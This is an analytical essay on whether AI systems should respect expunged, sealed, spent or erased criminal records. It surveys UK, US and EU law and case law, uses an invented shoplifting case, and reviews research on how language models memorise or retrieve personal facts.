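# Should AI systems honour expunged, spent and erased records about people?

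## What happens in law when a record is cleared?

A criminal record usually outlasts the sentence. Courts, police forces and state agencies keep a file of each arrest, charge and conviction, and employers, landlords and licensing bodies consult those files for years afterwards. Many legislatures have decided that this should stop for some records, mostly where the offence was minor and years have passed without another. Depending on the place, the law requires officials to destroy the file, closes it to the public, or treats the person as never having had a conviction. Under European data protection law, people can also ask private organisations to delete facts about them. A "cleared record" means one dealt with in any of these ways.

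Most of these facts were once public. A local paper may have printed them, and other websites may have copied the story. Developers train AI models on text from the web, so a model can mention a conviction long after the state has stopped acknowledging it, and a chatbot with a search tool can find the old page. Whether an AI system should honour the clearing is a fairly new question, and the statutes give little direct help because legislators wrote them with clerks, police officers, employers and background-check firms in mind.

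### Forms of clearing

Expungement is the strongest form, in which officials destroy the record or the law treats it as though it did not exist. Sealing closes the record to the public, but courts, police and some licensed users can still open it. In Britain, a conviction can become spent after a set period, and the person then need not disclose it for most purposes. Under data protection law, a person can request erasure by asking whoever holds the data to delete it, and this covers private copies.

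A pardon forgives an offence but does not necessarily hide the record of it. The Virginia bill *VA SB1339* (2021), as first filed and reproduced on LegiScan, defines a simple pardon as "official forgiveness of a crime". Some states go further, such as Connecticut, where officials must also erase the record after an absolute pardon.

| Form | What happens to the file | What the person may say | Who has to act on it |
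|---|---|---|---|
| Expungement | Officials destroy it or treat it as non-existent | Usually, that there was no arrest or conviction | Courts and police that held it |
| Sealing | It stays, closed to the public | Usually the same, with exceptions for sensitive jobs | Agencies that hold it; in some states also employers, landlords, insurers and background-check firms |
| Spent conviction | It stays | An answer that leaves the conviction out, except for exempted jobs | Courts, employers, officials with access to records |
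| Pardon | It usually stays; some states also erase it | That the state has forgiven the offence | The state that granted it |
| Erasure on request | The organisation deletes its own copy | The law sets no rule | The organisation that receives a valid request |

The name of a procedure does not reliably indicate what happens to the paper records. Connecticut calls its procedure "erasure", but the Connecticut General Assembly's 2026 supplement, *Criminal Records*, provides that automated erasure does not require anyone to destroy paper records. Britain has a rarer procedure called a disregard, mainly for people convicted of consensual same-sex acts that are no longer crimes. Section 96 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, *Effect of disregard for disclosure and other purposes*, treats a person whose conviction has been disregarded as not having committed the offence.

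### What the person may say

Legislatures use deeming clauses to settle what someone may answer when an employer asks about a cleared record, since closing the file does not settle this by itself. A deeming clause treats a person as never having been arrested or convicted. Section 4 of Britain's *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* is an early and thorough example. Once a conviction is spent, the person is "treated for all purposes in law as a person who has not committed" the offence, and nobody may bring evidence of it in most court proceedings.

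Subsection (2) covers questions asked outside court, such as those on a job application. The law treats any question about a person's past as not asking about spent convictions, so an answer that leaves them out is proper and carries no legal penalty. The rule covers questions put "to him or to any other person", so a former manager writing a reference may also leave the conviction out. Under subsection (3), a spent conviction is not a proper ground for dismissing someone or refusing to hire them. These rules also cover what the Act calls ancillary circumstances: the conduct itself, the proceedings and the sentence.

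Subsection (2) protects people who do not disclose a spent conviction, but it does not forbid anyone to disclose one. The Act's separate offence of unauthorised disclosure concerns official records and the people who handle them at work or obtain them dishonestly. How far a newspaper or a neighbour may mention a spent conviction depends on other law, including court rulings on truth and republication.

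How long a conviction takes to become spent depends on the sentence. Parliament shortened the periods for England and Wales with effect from 28 October 2023, and the official table in *Changes to the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* gives the old and new figures. For custodial sentences, the period starts at the end of the sentence.

| Sentence | Adults | Under 18 at conviction |
|---|---|---|
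| Community order | When the order ends | When the order ends |
| Custody of under 1 year | 12 months | 6 months |
| Custody of 1 to 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Custody of more than 4 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |

Before the change, a conviction with a custodial sentence of more than four years never became spent. That exclusion now applies only to serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences that drew more than four years, according to the Homecare Association's *Changes to the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act* (2025). The official *Guidance on the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974* notes that Scotland operates the Act somewhat differently and that Northern Ireland has its own legislation.

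A 1975 order lists jobs that fall outside the protection. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *Eligibility for Standard DBS checks legislation* (2026) reproduces the wording that stops section 4(2) from applying to the listed questions. Unlock's *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, a guide from a charity for people with convictions, gives nurses, social workers, teachers, solicitors, barristers and vets as examples. Applicants for these posts may have to declare a conviction they could lawfully leave out when applying to a supermarket.

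Connecticut's deeming clause is shorter and appears to go further. Under the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly, a person whose record the state has erased is "deemed to have never been arrested within the meaning of the general statutes" and "may so swear under oath". The person can therefore swear that they were never arrested, even though they were, without committing perjury. But the words "within the meaning of the general statutes" tie this legal fiction to Connecticut's own code, and courts have had to decide what, if anything, that means for people outside government.

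The rest of the Connecticut statute concerns files. Clerks and police may not disclose an erased record to anyone except its subject. The clerk must keep the record secure, or have it physically destroyed if the accused asks and three years have passed since the case ended. Published court decisions stay as they are. A note to the statute cites an appellate ruling that erasure does not stop witnesses from testifying to what they personally remember.

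### Automatic clearing

Traditionally, someone who wanted a record cleared had to petition a court, and few did. *Illinois 'Clean Slate' law allows automatic sealing of nonviolent criminal records* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that supporters of reform cited a study in which only 10% of eligible people in Illinois went through the process. Under a clean-slate law, state agencies search their own databases for eligible records and seal or expunge them without a petition.

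Pennsylvania passed the first clean-slate law in 2018. Illinois became the 13th clean-slate state when its governor signed a bill on 16 January 2026, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Illinois enacts Nation's broadest automatic sealing law*. Missouri followed, and by July 2026 Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments automate record clearing, counted 14 states and the District of Columbia.

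Automatic sealing can begin years after a governor signs the law. Illinois will start in January 2029 and work through records created between 1970 and 2028 in three waves, the last due by January 2034. Dougherty cites advocates' estimate that 1.74 million of the 2.2 million Illinois adults with a record could have it partly or fully sealed. Those records stay open until their wave is processed, unless the people concerned petition to have them sealed sooner.

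Virginia passed its law in 2021, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Clean Slate Initiative's *Virginia's Clean Slate Implementation Started This July* (2026), petitions and the automatic sealing of some dismissed charges began in July, and automatic sealing of certain misdemeanour convictions on 1 October. The organisation, which campaigns for these laws, estimates that 415,000 Virginians stand to benefit in some way. Egitto (2026), in *Many Virginians' criminal convictions about to be sealed under 'Clean Slate' law*, puts the number of records due for automatic sealing at over 100,000.

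Shoplifting is on Virginia's list of offences that can be sealed automatically. Under the Code of Virginia's *Automatic sealing of offenses resulting in conviction*, a conviction qualifies after seven years if the person has had no further conviction in any US jurisdiction, excluding traffic infractions. A conviction on the same day for an offence not on the list blocks automatic sealing.

The Code of Virginia's chapter *Sealing of Criminal History Record Information and Court Records* governs the whole scheme and sets out the procedure. At least once a month, the State Police search their central database for qualifying convictions and send a list to the court system. The clerk of each circuit court turns the list into an order, a judge signs it, and the clerk reports back to the police. The police then close their own file and notify the agencies and individuals they know have a copy. The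 order contains the names and is itself sealed. The procedure for convictions has no step for notifying the person concerned, so some people will have a sealed record without knowing it.

### Who keeps access

Government can still use a sealed record. The Code of Virginia lists 28 purposes for which officials may release one. They include checks on gun buyers, police recruitment, jobs where federal law requires a criminal record check, jobs with national security requirements, child custody cases and official research. Courts must still consider a sealed conviction at sentencing. In a few of these settings, including police recruitment and custody cases, a person who knowingly conceals a sealed conviction risks a perjury charge.

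For everyone else, the answer depends on who gives it. The person may deny the conviction to state and local agencies and to private employers in Virginia. Police must reply that no record exists. A court clerk must reply that the record is under seal and that only a court order can open it, which reveals that there is a record. Of the three answers the statute permits or requires, only the clerk's is literally accurate.

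Virginia also places duties on private parties. Most employers, along with schools, landlords and insurers, may not require applicants to disclose a sealed record, and a wilful breach is a crime. The strictest duties fall on a "business screening service", which the Code of Virginia's *Dissemination of criminal history records and traffic history records* defines as anyone in the business of collecting, assembling, evaluating or disseminating Virginia criminal or traffic records, except government bodies and the news media. Such a firm must register with the State Police to receive sealing orders. When it knows that a record is sealed, it must promptly "delete" it, wherever the record came from. Here "delete" means that the firm must stop passing the record on, though it may keep a copy to resolve disputes. A firm that breaks these rules owes the person $1,000 or the actual damage, whichever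 is greater, plus legal costs.

The register on the Virginia State Police's *Business Screening Services* page listed 32 firms by early August 2026. Nearly all of them screen job applicants or tenants or deal in records, and none is a well-known AI developer. This is roughly what the definition would lead one to expect. A company that sells a tenant-screening tool built on a language model would seem to meet it, but a company that incidentally collected some Virginia convictions while gathering billions of web pages to train a general chatbot fits it much less clearly.

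In Connecticut, a company's duties depend on how it got the data. Anyone who buys criminal records from the courts or police, or asks for fifty or more cases at once, must obtain updates, normally monthly, before disclosing those records. They must also permanently delete erased records within 30 days of receiving notice. These duties would therefore apply to a developer that bought court data in bulk, but not to one that copied the same names from newspaper websites.

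### Erasure on request in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, if it is established in the EU, offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Most duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. Police and prosecutors dealing with crime come under separate rules.

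Under Article 10, an organisation may handle data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. These rules apply however old the conviction is, so a private company needs legal authority to compile last week's convictions as well as old ones.

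Article 17 contains the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. A controller must delete a person's data without undue delay if any of these grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue (for direct marketing, the objection is enough);
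- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires deletion;
- the controller collected the data in offering an online service to a child.

A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the cost and the available technology, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies removed. A search engine often responds by delisting the page, which means it removes the link from results for searches of the person's name but the page itself stays online.

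The right to erasure does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, which is why newspapers can often keep their archives. It also does not apply where the data is needed to meet a legal obligation, carry out an official task, protect public health, or bring or defend legal claims, or for archiving, research or statistics that deletion would make impossible or seriously impair.

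None of the grounds mentions spent or sealed convictions. National clearing law can still strengthen a request. Once a country has decided that employers should disregard a conviction, a controller will find it harder to show that it needs the record or has an overriding reason to keep it.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It produces an answer by doing this repeatedly. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine each prediction. In training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model can then reproduce some passages from that text in response to a suitable question, even though the weights don't store web pages as files. Researchers call this memorisation. Deleting a page from the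 web after training doesn't change the weights.

A model can also receive facts while it is in use. In retrieval, the system searches the web or a database when someone asks a question, and the model reads the results. The user may also supply a document, such as a court file or background report. Neither route changes the model's weights, and the model normally loses access to the text when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. A cleared conviction may reach an answer by any of these routes, and a remedy for one may not work for the others.

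### The case of Ms R.

Ms R. is an invented person with an ordinary record. The legal dates in her timeline are real.

- **March 2016.** A Virginia court convicts Ms R. of misdemeanour shoplifting. Twelve web pages report it.
- **March 2023.** Seven years have passed without another conviction. Nothing happens, because the sealing law is not yet in force.
- **Early 2026.** A developer trains a language model on a collection of web text that includes the twelve pages.
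- **1 July 2026.** Virginia's sealing law takes effect.
- **1 October 2026.** Automatic sealing begins for convictions like hers.
- **November 2026.** Her name appears on a monthly list, a judge signs the order, and the State Police seal the record.

From that point the police must tell most enquirers that no record exists, and Ms R. may tell a private employer in Virginia the same. The twelve pages are still online, and the model's weights have not changed since the spring. The police notify known holders of the record and registered screening firms, but the developer is neither, so it is not notified. If Ms R. applies for a flat, the landlord may not require her to disclose the conviction. That ban does not cover typing her name into a chatbot, because it concerns what the landlord demands of the applicant.

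| Law | Whom it binds | Does it name AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, section 4 | Courts and tribunals; employers; anyone who relies on a question about a person's past | No |
| Connecticut erasure statute, § 54-142a | Court clerks, police, prosecutors | No |
| Connecticut bulk-data rule, § 54-142e | Buyers of criminal records from courts or police, and anyone who requests 50 or more cases | No, but it would cover a developer that obtained records this way |
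| Virginia sealing chapter, general rules | State agencies, courts, most employers, schools, landlords, insurers | No |
| Virginia screening rule, § 19.2-392.16 | Firms in the business of Virginia criminal or traffic records; not the news media | No, and a general chatbot fits the definition poorly |
| Illinois Clean Slate Act | State Police and circuit clerks, who must close records to the public and to background-check firms | No |
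| GDPR, Article 10 | Any organisation under the regulation that handles conviction data | No, but it applies to developers that handle such data |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Controllers | No, and lawyers dispute whether it reaches a model's weights |

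## Is a cleared record still true, and who may repeat it?

A deeming clause lets Ms R. say that she has no conviction, but someone who says she has one isn't necessarily lying. People with cleared records have sued newspapers, political campaigners and search engines for repeating the old facts. Judges in these cases have mostly accepted that the event happened and that clearing the record changed only its legal effects. In American courts, the truth of the statement has usually settled the case. European courts also accept that the statement is true, but then ask whether the particular organisation still has a good enough reason to link it to the person's name.

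### The American cases

In August 2010 police searched Lorraine Martin's home in Greenwich, Connecticut, reported finding drugs, and arrested her and her two sons. Local news sites ran short, accurate reports. The state later dropped the charges and erased the record, after which Connecticut law deemed her never to have been arrested. The publishers refused to take the articles down, so she sued them for libel and three related wrongs. She accepted that the articles were true in 2010 but argued that they became false on 11 January 2012, when by her account the erasure took effect, and that the publishers were liable for leaving them up after that date.

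In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2013), a US district judge in Connecticut rejected this, mainly because of the wording. The clause is limited to Connecticut's own statutes, and the judge took it to mean only that Martin could deny the arrest in court and other official proceedings. An earlier Connecticut judge had drawn this distinction, writing that erasure "operates in the legal sphere, not the historical sphere". Among private parties, the erasure laws restrict only consumer reporting agencies, the firms that sell background checks. The judge in *Martin* also thought that a law allowing damages for true and newsworthy statements would breach the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, and that courts should avoid reading a statute that way if they can.

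The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the decision on 28 January 2015, according to FindLaw's *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015). Eric Goldman, a law professor, quotes the main passage on his blog, in *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can’t Be Erased From the Internet*. The court held that the statute creates legal fictions but "cannot undo historical facts or convert once true facts into falsehoods". A legal fiction is something the law treats as true for certain purposes, without requiring anyone to believe it. This one binds officials but doesn't require anyone else to forget the arrest. The First Amendment Coalition, a US free-speech group, reproduces the court's comparison with witnesses, who may still describe the conduct behind an erased arrest at a later trial. The court reasoned that an accurate news story is no more unlawful than their testimony.

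Martin's fallback argument matters more for AI systems. She argued that the articles may have misled readers by mentioning the arrest and leaving out how the case ended. The appeals court disagreed, because reasonable readers know that prosecutors sometimes drop charges. Insurance Journal (2015) quotes her lawyer's complaint that online stories are "perpetually fresh and available on the newsstands". The Reporters Committee's *Martin v. Hearst*, a summary of a brief from a press-freedom organisation, argues instead that libel law does not oblige a publisher to update a report that was accurate when it appeared. An essay on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason, argues for a middle course of adding acquittals and reversed convictions, because they are easy to verify and a one-line addition greatly benefits the person for little work. That seems right for acquittals, but it helps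 much less with a sealed conviction, because the added line would repeat the fact that the state has closed to the public.

The appeals court left two questions open. Goldman points out that its opinion never discusses the First Amendment, so it decided what Connecticut's statute means but not whether a legislature could constitutionally write a broader one. Goldman thinks a law extending erasure to publishers would "unquestionably" be unconstitutional. The articles also all dated from 2010, so the court did not have to consider new statements about the arrest written after the erasure, which is what a chatbot produces each time someone asks.

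New Jersey's highest court had already ruled on new statements about an expunged conviction. G.D. received a five-year prison term in 1993 for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute it, and a judge expunged the record in June 2006. The next year a local party organisation mailed voters thousands of flyers attacking a state senate candidate who had once employed G.D., and one of them called G.D. a drug dealer who had gone to jail for five years. Albin (2011) wrote for a unanimous court in *G.D. v. Bernard Kenny and The Hudson County Democratic Organization, Inc* that the campaigners could rely on truth as a defence. Under the ruling, expungement lets G.D. misrepresent his past, but "it does not alter the metaphysical truth of his past", and people who know about the conviction need not keep silent.

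The opinion goes further than the Connecticut case in two ways. The consultant behind the flyers said he had not known of the expungement, and the court held that knowing would have made no difference to the libel claim. New Jersey also makes it an offence to reveal a record that one knows to be expunged. Read literally, the statute would cover the flyers or a neighbour's gossip, but the court rejected that reading. It held that the statute clearly binds the agencies that hold the records, and that the legislature could not have meant to punish people for speaking truthfully about long-public information they had obtained lawfully.

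The privacy claims failed too. G.D. had pleaded guilty in open court, the judgment had been a public record for thirteen years, and commercial data companies could have copied it at any time. The state prisons department still listed the conviction on its website in August 2008, more than two years after the expungement order. EPIC, a privacy campaign group that filed a brief in the case, had argued that an expungement is a judge's finding about fairness, which deserves respect "regardless of new business practices or technological change". It also argued that a database that omits the expungement contains an error. I think the second argument is better, though it is a stronger reason to correct a database than to stop someone from mentioning the conviction.

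Courts in other states agree. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Publishers not liable for internet posting of “erased” arrest records* quotes an Oregon appeals court, which said that the statute "authorizes certain persons to misrepresent their own past" but does not make the misrepresentation true. None of these rulings binds a Virginia court, but the First Amendment applies there too. A newspaper that leaves one of the twelve pages about Ms R. online is almost certainly legally safe, and a developer whose chatbot accurately states that a court convicted her of shoplifting in 2016 could make the same argument.

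That argument has limits. The flyers were election speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost anything else, and a question to a chatbot about a prospective tenant is not election speech. Albin also set apart the case of someone who widely publicises a criminal charge while knowingly leaving out that it proved baseless, since that could create a false impression of guilt. A model does something similar, though not knowingly, when it repeats a charge from an arrest report without having seen the dismissal.

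### Two businessmen against Google

In England, section 8 of the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 lets a publisher defend a libel claim over a spent conviction by proving that the statement was true, unless the claimant proves malice. Warby (2018), the High Court judge in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*, explained malice as an irrelevant, spiteful or improper motive. A publisher can therefore be liable for damages over a true statement published with such a motive.

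Malice is hard to apply to a chatbot, so a court would have to look for the motive in the user or in the developer, who has probably never heard of the person with the record. A user who had a chatbot compile a neighbour's spent convictions and then posted the list to drive the neighbour out would be a plausible defendant. The developer could become one only after somebody had complained to it.

In the case before Warby, two businessmen, anonymous in the judgment, wanted Google to stop showing links to reports of their convictions when people searched for their names. They relied on data protection law and a newer English civil wrong called misuse of private information, not on libel. Both men's convictions were spent, but only one of them won.

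| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy connected with a property business that dealt with the public; a £3.3 million fraud | Conspiracy; he let investigators tap phones and hack computers to find out who was targeting his company |
| Plea | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Sentence | 4 years | 6 months |
| Why the conviction was spent | Parliament widened the Act in 2014 | It would have become spent under the old rules too |
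| Remorse | None | Genuine, in the judge's view |
| Present work | Business lending | Business in a different field from the one where he offended |
| Accuracy of the reports | No material error proved | One newspaper article was misleading |
| Result | Links stay | Google must delist; no damages |

NT1's lawyer first relied on the deeming clause in section 4 of the 1974 Act, but by the end of the trial nobody was arguing that it decided the case. Warby read the section as a statement of policy. As a rule of thumb, a person's right to respect for private life comes into play on the date the conviction becomes spent. From then on, the fact that it is spent will normally weigh heavily against further disclosure. The judge still weighs that fact against the public's interest in the information, and neither starts with priority.

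Little weighed in NT1's favour. If his sentence had been one day longer, the conviction could never have become spent under the law in force in 2018. He had also paid a reputation firm to post claims about his flawless integrity, and Warby thought that accurate search results usefully corrected them. He was still lending large sums, and people deciding whether to deal with him had a reason to know about a fraud he had never admitted. Much of the harm he described had happened before the conviction was spent. NT2's crime, by contrast, gave customers and investors almost no indication of how he would treat them. There was no sign that he would repeat it, and he had school-age children whom the search results could affect.

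Some of this reasoning is out of date, because NT1's conviction would no longer be at the edge of the scheme after the reform of October 2023. His conduct since prison would still count against him. Warby also applied the policy of section 8 to data protection, so a claim that is mainly about damage to reputation is weaker, whatever its legal label, if the publisher was accurate and acted in good faith.

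If Ms R.'s case arose in England, it would look much more like NT2's. Her offence was minor, she has no public role, and she has stayed out of trouble for ten years. The one point against her is that shoplifting is a crime of dishonesty, which might matter to a shop hiring a cashier.

### Search engines and archives in European law

NT1 and NT2 could sue because of *Google Spain*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in May 2014. A Spanish newspaper had put online an old official notice about an auction of a man's property to recover debts. The notice still came up in searches for his name sixteen years after it was first published. The court held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data in its results, separately from the newspaper. A person can therefore ask the search engine to delist a page even if the page is lawful and accurate.

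The court's main reason was that a name search gives anyone a "structured overview" of a person, assembled from scattered pages that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The newspaper could also claim the special protection that data protection law gives to journalism, which the search engine apparently could not. The court added that privacy would override the public's interest "as a general rule", depending on how sensitive the information is and whether the person has a role in public life. Warby read this as a prediction about how most cases would turn out, not as an instruction to give privacy extra weight. He cites Google's own figures, which show requests to delist almost 1.9 million links by October 2017.

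The same court considered criminal proceedings in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), a case from France. One of the four applicants had been investigated over the funding of a political party, and the case ended without a trial. Another had been sentenced to seven years in prison for sexually assaulting children. The court held that the strict rules on criminal data apply to a search engine operator once someone asks it to delist a page. The operator must then consider how serious the offence was, how the proceedings ended, how much time has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, the public's interest at the time of the request, the content and form of the publication, and its consequences for the person.

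The court added that even when a request fails and the links may stay, the search engine operator must order the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, in particular by listing pages that report the outcome first. This is close to the Volokh Conspiracy's proposal, but it binds the search engine instead of the newspaper. It helps the applicant whose case collapsed. It would not help Ms R. and might harm her, because a page headed "conviction now sealed" still reveals that she was convicted.

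Since *Hurbain v Belgium* in 2023, it has been less certain that European newspapers are safe as long as their articles are accurate. In 1994 the Belgian daily *Le Soir* named a doctor who had caused a car crash that killed two people. The doctor was later convicted, served the sentence, and obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the paper put its archive online, where a search for the doctor's name brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace the name in the online version with the letter X. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, held by twelve votes to five that the order did not violate the publisher's freedom of expression.

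The judges accepted that the integrity of press archives deserves protection, and set out what national courts should weigh before ordering a change:

- the nature of the archived information;
- the time since the events, and since the article appeared in print and online;
- whether the information is still of interest today;
- whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since;
- the harm that continued online availability does to the person;
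- how easily people can reach the article in the archive;
- the effect of the order on freedom of expression, and on the press in particular.

It helped that the order was narrow: the article stayed online without the name, and anyone who needed the original could consult the printed paper. The court also held that publishers need not search their archives for old names and have to do the weighing only when someone asks.

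### Which of them a chatbot resembles

| Who repeats the fact | What it does | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Reports an event as news | May publish the truth | May usually publish; in England, not with malice |
| Online archive | Keeps the report available | No duty to remove or update in the cases above | May have to remove the name on request |
| Search engine | Connects a name to pages | Probably as free as the newspaper | Must delist on a valid request, and must put the outcome first |
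| Background-check firm | Sells records to people making decisions | Must drop cleared records in some states | Needs specific legal authority to handle conviction data |

Which row an organisation falls in depends largely on whether a person's name is used to find the fact, and on whether the organisation assembles a profile or contributes to a public debate. Whether the fact is true makes little difference. The background-check firm has the heaviest duties because its customers use its reports to decide who gets a job or a flat. In Europe, it also matters how much a remedy removes from the historical record. Delisting leaves the page online, and the X in *Le Soir* left the printed article intact, so the judges could protect one person without removing much.

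Goldman thinks it "illogical and indefensible" to place duties on search engines that publishers do not have, and notes that the reasoning in Martin's case would protect a search engine as fully as the original newspaper. *Hurbain* has since narrowed that difference in Europe. There is still a sensible reason to treat search engines and publishers differently, since almost nobody comes across a ten-year-old court report except by searching for a name.

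If a landlord asks a chatbot about Ms R. and it searches the web and describes what it finds, it is doing nearly what a search engine does, and the case for similar duties is strong. The likeness is imperfect because delisting only affects searches for the person's name, and a chatbot often writes its own queries. It can turn a question about Ms R. into a search for shoplifting cases in her town, which returns pages that a search for her name would not.

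When a model recites a conviction from memory, its developer might prefer to compare it to a person who remembers the case. Albin wrote that expungement "cannot banish memories", and a model's weights are at least loosely like a memory. But the memories in that opinion belonged to neighbours and people who had followed the case, who could each tell only so many others, while a model can repeat the conviction to anyone who types the name. It also combines what it has absorbed from many pages into a single answer, the structured overview that worried the judges in *Google Spain*, and it may omit the date or the link that would show the landlord how old the story is.

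The comparison with a newspaper archive is weaker still. People consult an archive to see what a paper printed at the time, so changing an article damages the record of both the press and the event. Nobody needs a chatbot to preserve the wording of a 2016 crime report. The public does have an interest in what chatbots can tell them, as Warby accepted for search engines. A rule that no model may mention an old crime would harm historians and voters. The public interest is much stronger for a politician's fraud than for Ms R.'s shoplifting.

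A landlord who uploads a court record and asks for a summary already has the fact, so the chatbot is closer to an assistant reading the record aloud than to any of the four. But a company that builds the same model into a tenant-screening product is still the background-check firm.

All of these comparisons fail when the answer is wrong. The American defence requires the statement to be substantially true, and NT2 won on one article simply because it was misleading. Even a search engine, which copies text, can produce errors. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a Google preview of a Texas legal digest joined the end of a child-indecency case to the name of Colin O'Kroley, whose unrelated case came next on the list. O'Kroley lost because a US statute, Section 230, protects online services from liability for information that others provide. That protection is much less certain for a chatbot, which composes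 its own sentences. If it merges Ms R. with someone of the same name, or reports shoplifting as burglary, the developer may be unable to rely on either truth or Section 230.

Even in Europe, the duties these rulings describe for search engines and archives start when the person makes a request. NT1 and NT2 could search for their own names, see the same results as everyone else, and identify the links they objected to. But Ms R. can ask a chatbot about herself and get a harmless answer, while a landlord who words the question differently reads about what happened in 2016.

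## How do cleared records reach an AI system, and how would it learn they were cleared?

An answer can attribute a criminal record to Ms R. through memorisation, retrieval or a document supplied by the user, and the model can also invent a conviction. The sealing order of November 2026 doesn't by itself prevent any of the four.

### Memorisation

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of passages of its training text word for word, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Later work by Carlini and others found that a model reproduces more of its training text when it is larger, when the training data contain more copies of a passage, and when the prompt supplies more of the original wording.

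Developers often remove near-identical pages from their training data, and this greatly reduces memorisation, according to the survey of earlier work in *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025). If all twelve sites with pages about Ms R. reprinted the same police notice, the model may have trained on it only once. If reporters wrote their own versions, more of them would stay in the data, and the model would have several chances to learn the link between her name and the offence. Larger models are also more likely to paraphrase a passage. A landlord is unlikely to know how the 2016 article began, which gives Ms R. some protection against word-for-word recall but less against a paraphrase.

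Staufer built a test called WikiMem that measures these links between people and facts directly. It takes a true statement, such as that a certain person's occupation is biologist, and compares it with the same sentence containing 100 wrong occupations. The comparison relies on the model's surprise at a sentence, known as the negative log-likelihood. For a sentence made of word fragments $w_1, \dots, w_T$, this is

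$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

so a sentence that the model finds likely has a low value. The score for a person $h$ and a candidate fact $v$ is

$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big].$$

Here $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "this person", and $\tilde h$ stands for garbled variants of the real name. The first bracket is the drop in surprise when the real name replaces "this person". The second subtracts the drop that the garbled names produce, so that guessing French citizenship from a French-sounding name doesn't raise the score. If the true fact scores highest among the candidates, the model has probably learned it.

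Staufer ran the test on 15 open models with 200 people from Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The test covered five facts about each person (occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship), each phrased in eleven ways. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known. Larger models did not always memorise more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 18.7% for the lesser-known group, although larger models tended to hold the facts they had memorised more firmly. One Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored only 6.9%, and had memorised none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people.

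These percentages come from a strict count, in which the true fact had to come first in every phrasing. When Staufer required it to come first in only one phrasing, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rose above 80%. The looser count seems more relevant to privacy, since a landlord needs only one question that works. Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the scores, though an earlier study found that such details help with extraction.

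These rates are hard to apply to Ms R. Even the lesser-known people in the sample have Wikidata entries, which most private individuals do not. Most pages about a person also tend to mention their occupation or citizenship, or at least make it obvious, while a shoplifting conviction appears only where someone reported it. WikiMem has sentence templates for convictions, but convictions were not among the five facts in this test. The rate for a single fact about someone like her is probably well below 22%, at least on the strict count.

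Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the method to commercial chatbots and came closer to testing it on ordinary people. They let 303 EU residents enter their own names, choose from 50 personal features and judge the output of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The participants judged 45% of its top guesses correct.

GPT-4o seems to infer much of this from people's names. It got gender right 94.4% of the time and did worst on height, date of birth and weight. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Eight participants tested it on the number of people they had killed, and seven judged the answer correct, presumably because it was zero.

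There is also some sign of memorisation. Accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest, but this may be partly because people are more willing to post facts that are easy to guess. Most participants chose to test demographic or physical traits or their origins, so the study is weak evidence about convictions.

The models in both studies are older than the ones most people use in late 2026. In Staufer and Morehouse's separate test on 100 famous people, the large commercial models had an average F1 score (a measure that combines accuracy and coverage) of 0.48, against 0.22 for the small open ones. Newer models may therefore hold more about obscure people too, but Staufer's results for Llama and Mistral are a reason not to assume so. A model could plausibly have memorised information about someone named on twelve pages, but that is probably not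 the most likely way for a landlord to find out about a cleared record.

### Search, uploads and invention

Search is the more likely way, because it needs only one page. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that typically starts from a person's full name and affiliation, searches the web and assembles a profile. The profiles were more than 90% accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The researchers were not looking for criminal records, and they describe an attacker who might start from an academic profile. Someone with such a profile may have more information online than Ms R. But finding her conviction would be easier than much of the work the paper covers, such as inferring facts that no page states or combining clues from several sites, because the 2016 reports state the conviction next to her name.

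Taking a page down works better against retrieval than against memorisation, because a page that disappears from the web will eventually disappear from search results. It may not work at once, as Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI search products still showed details from posts after the posts were gone.

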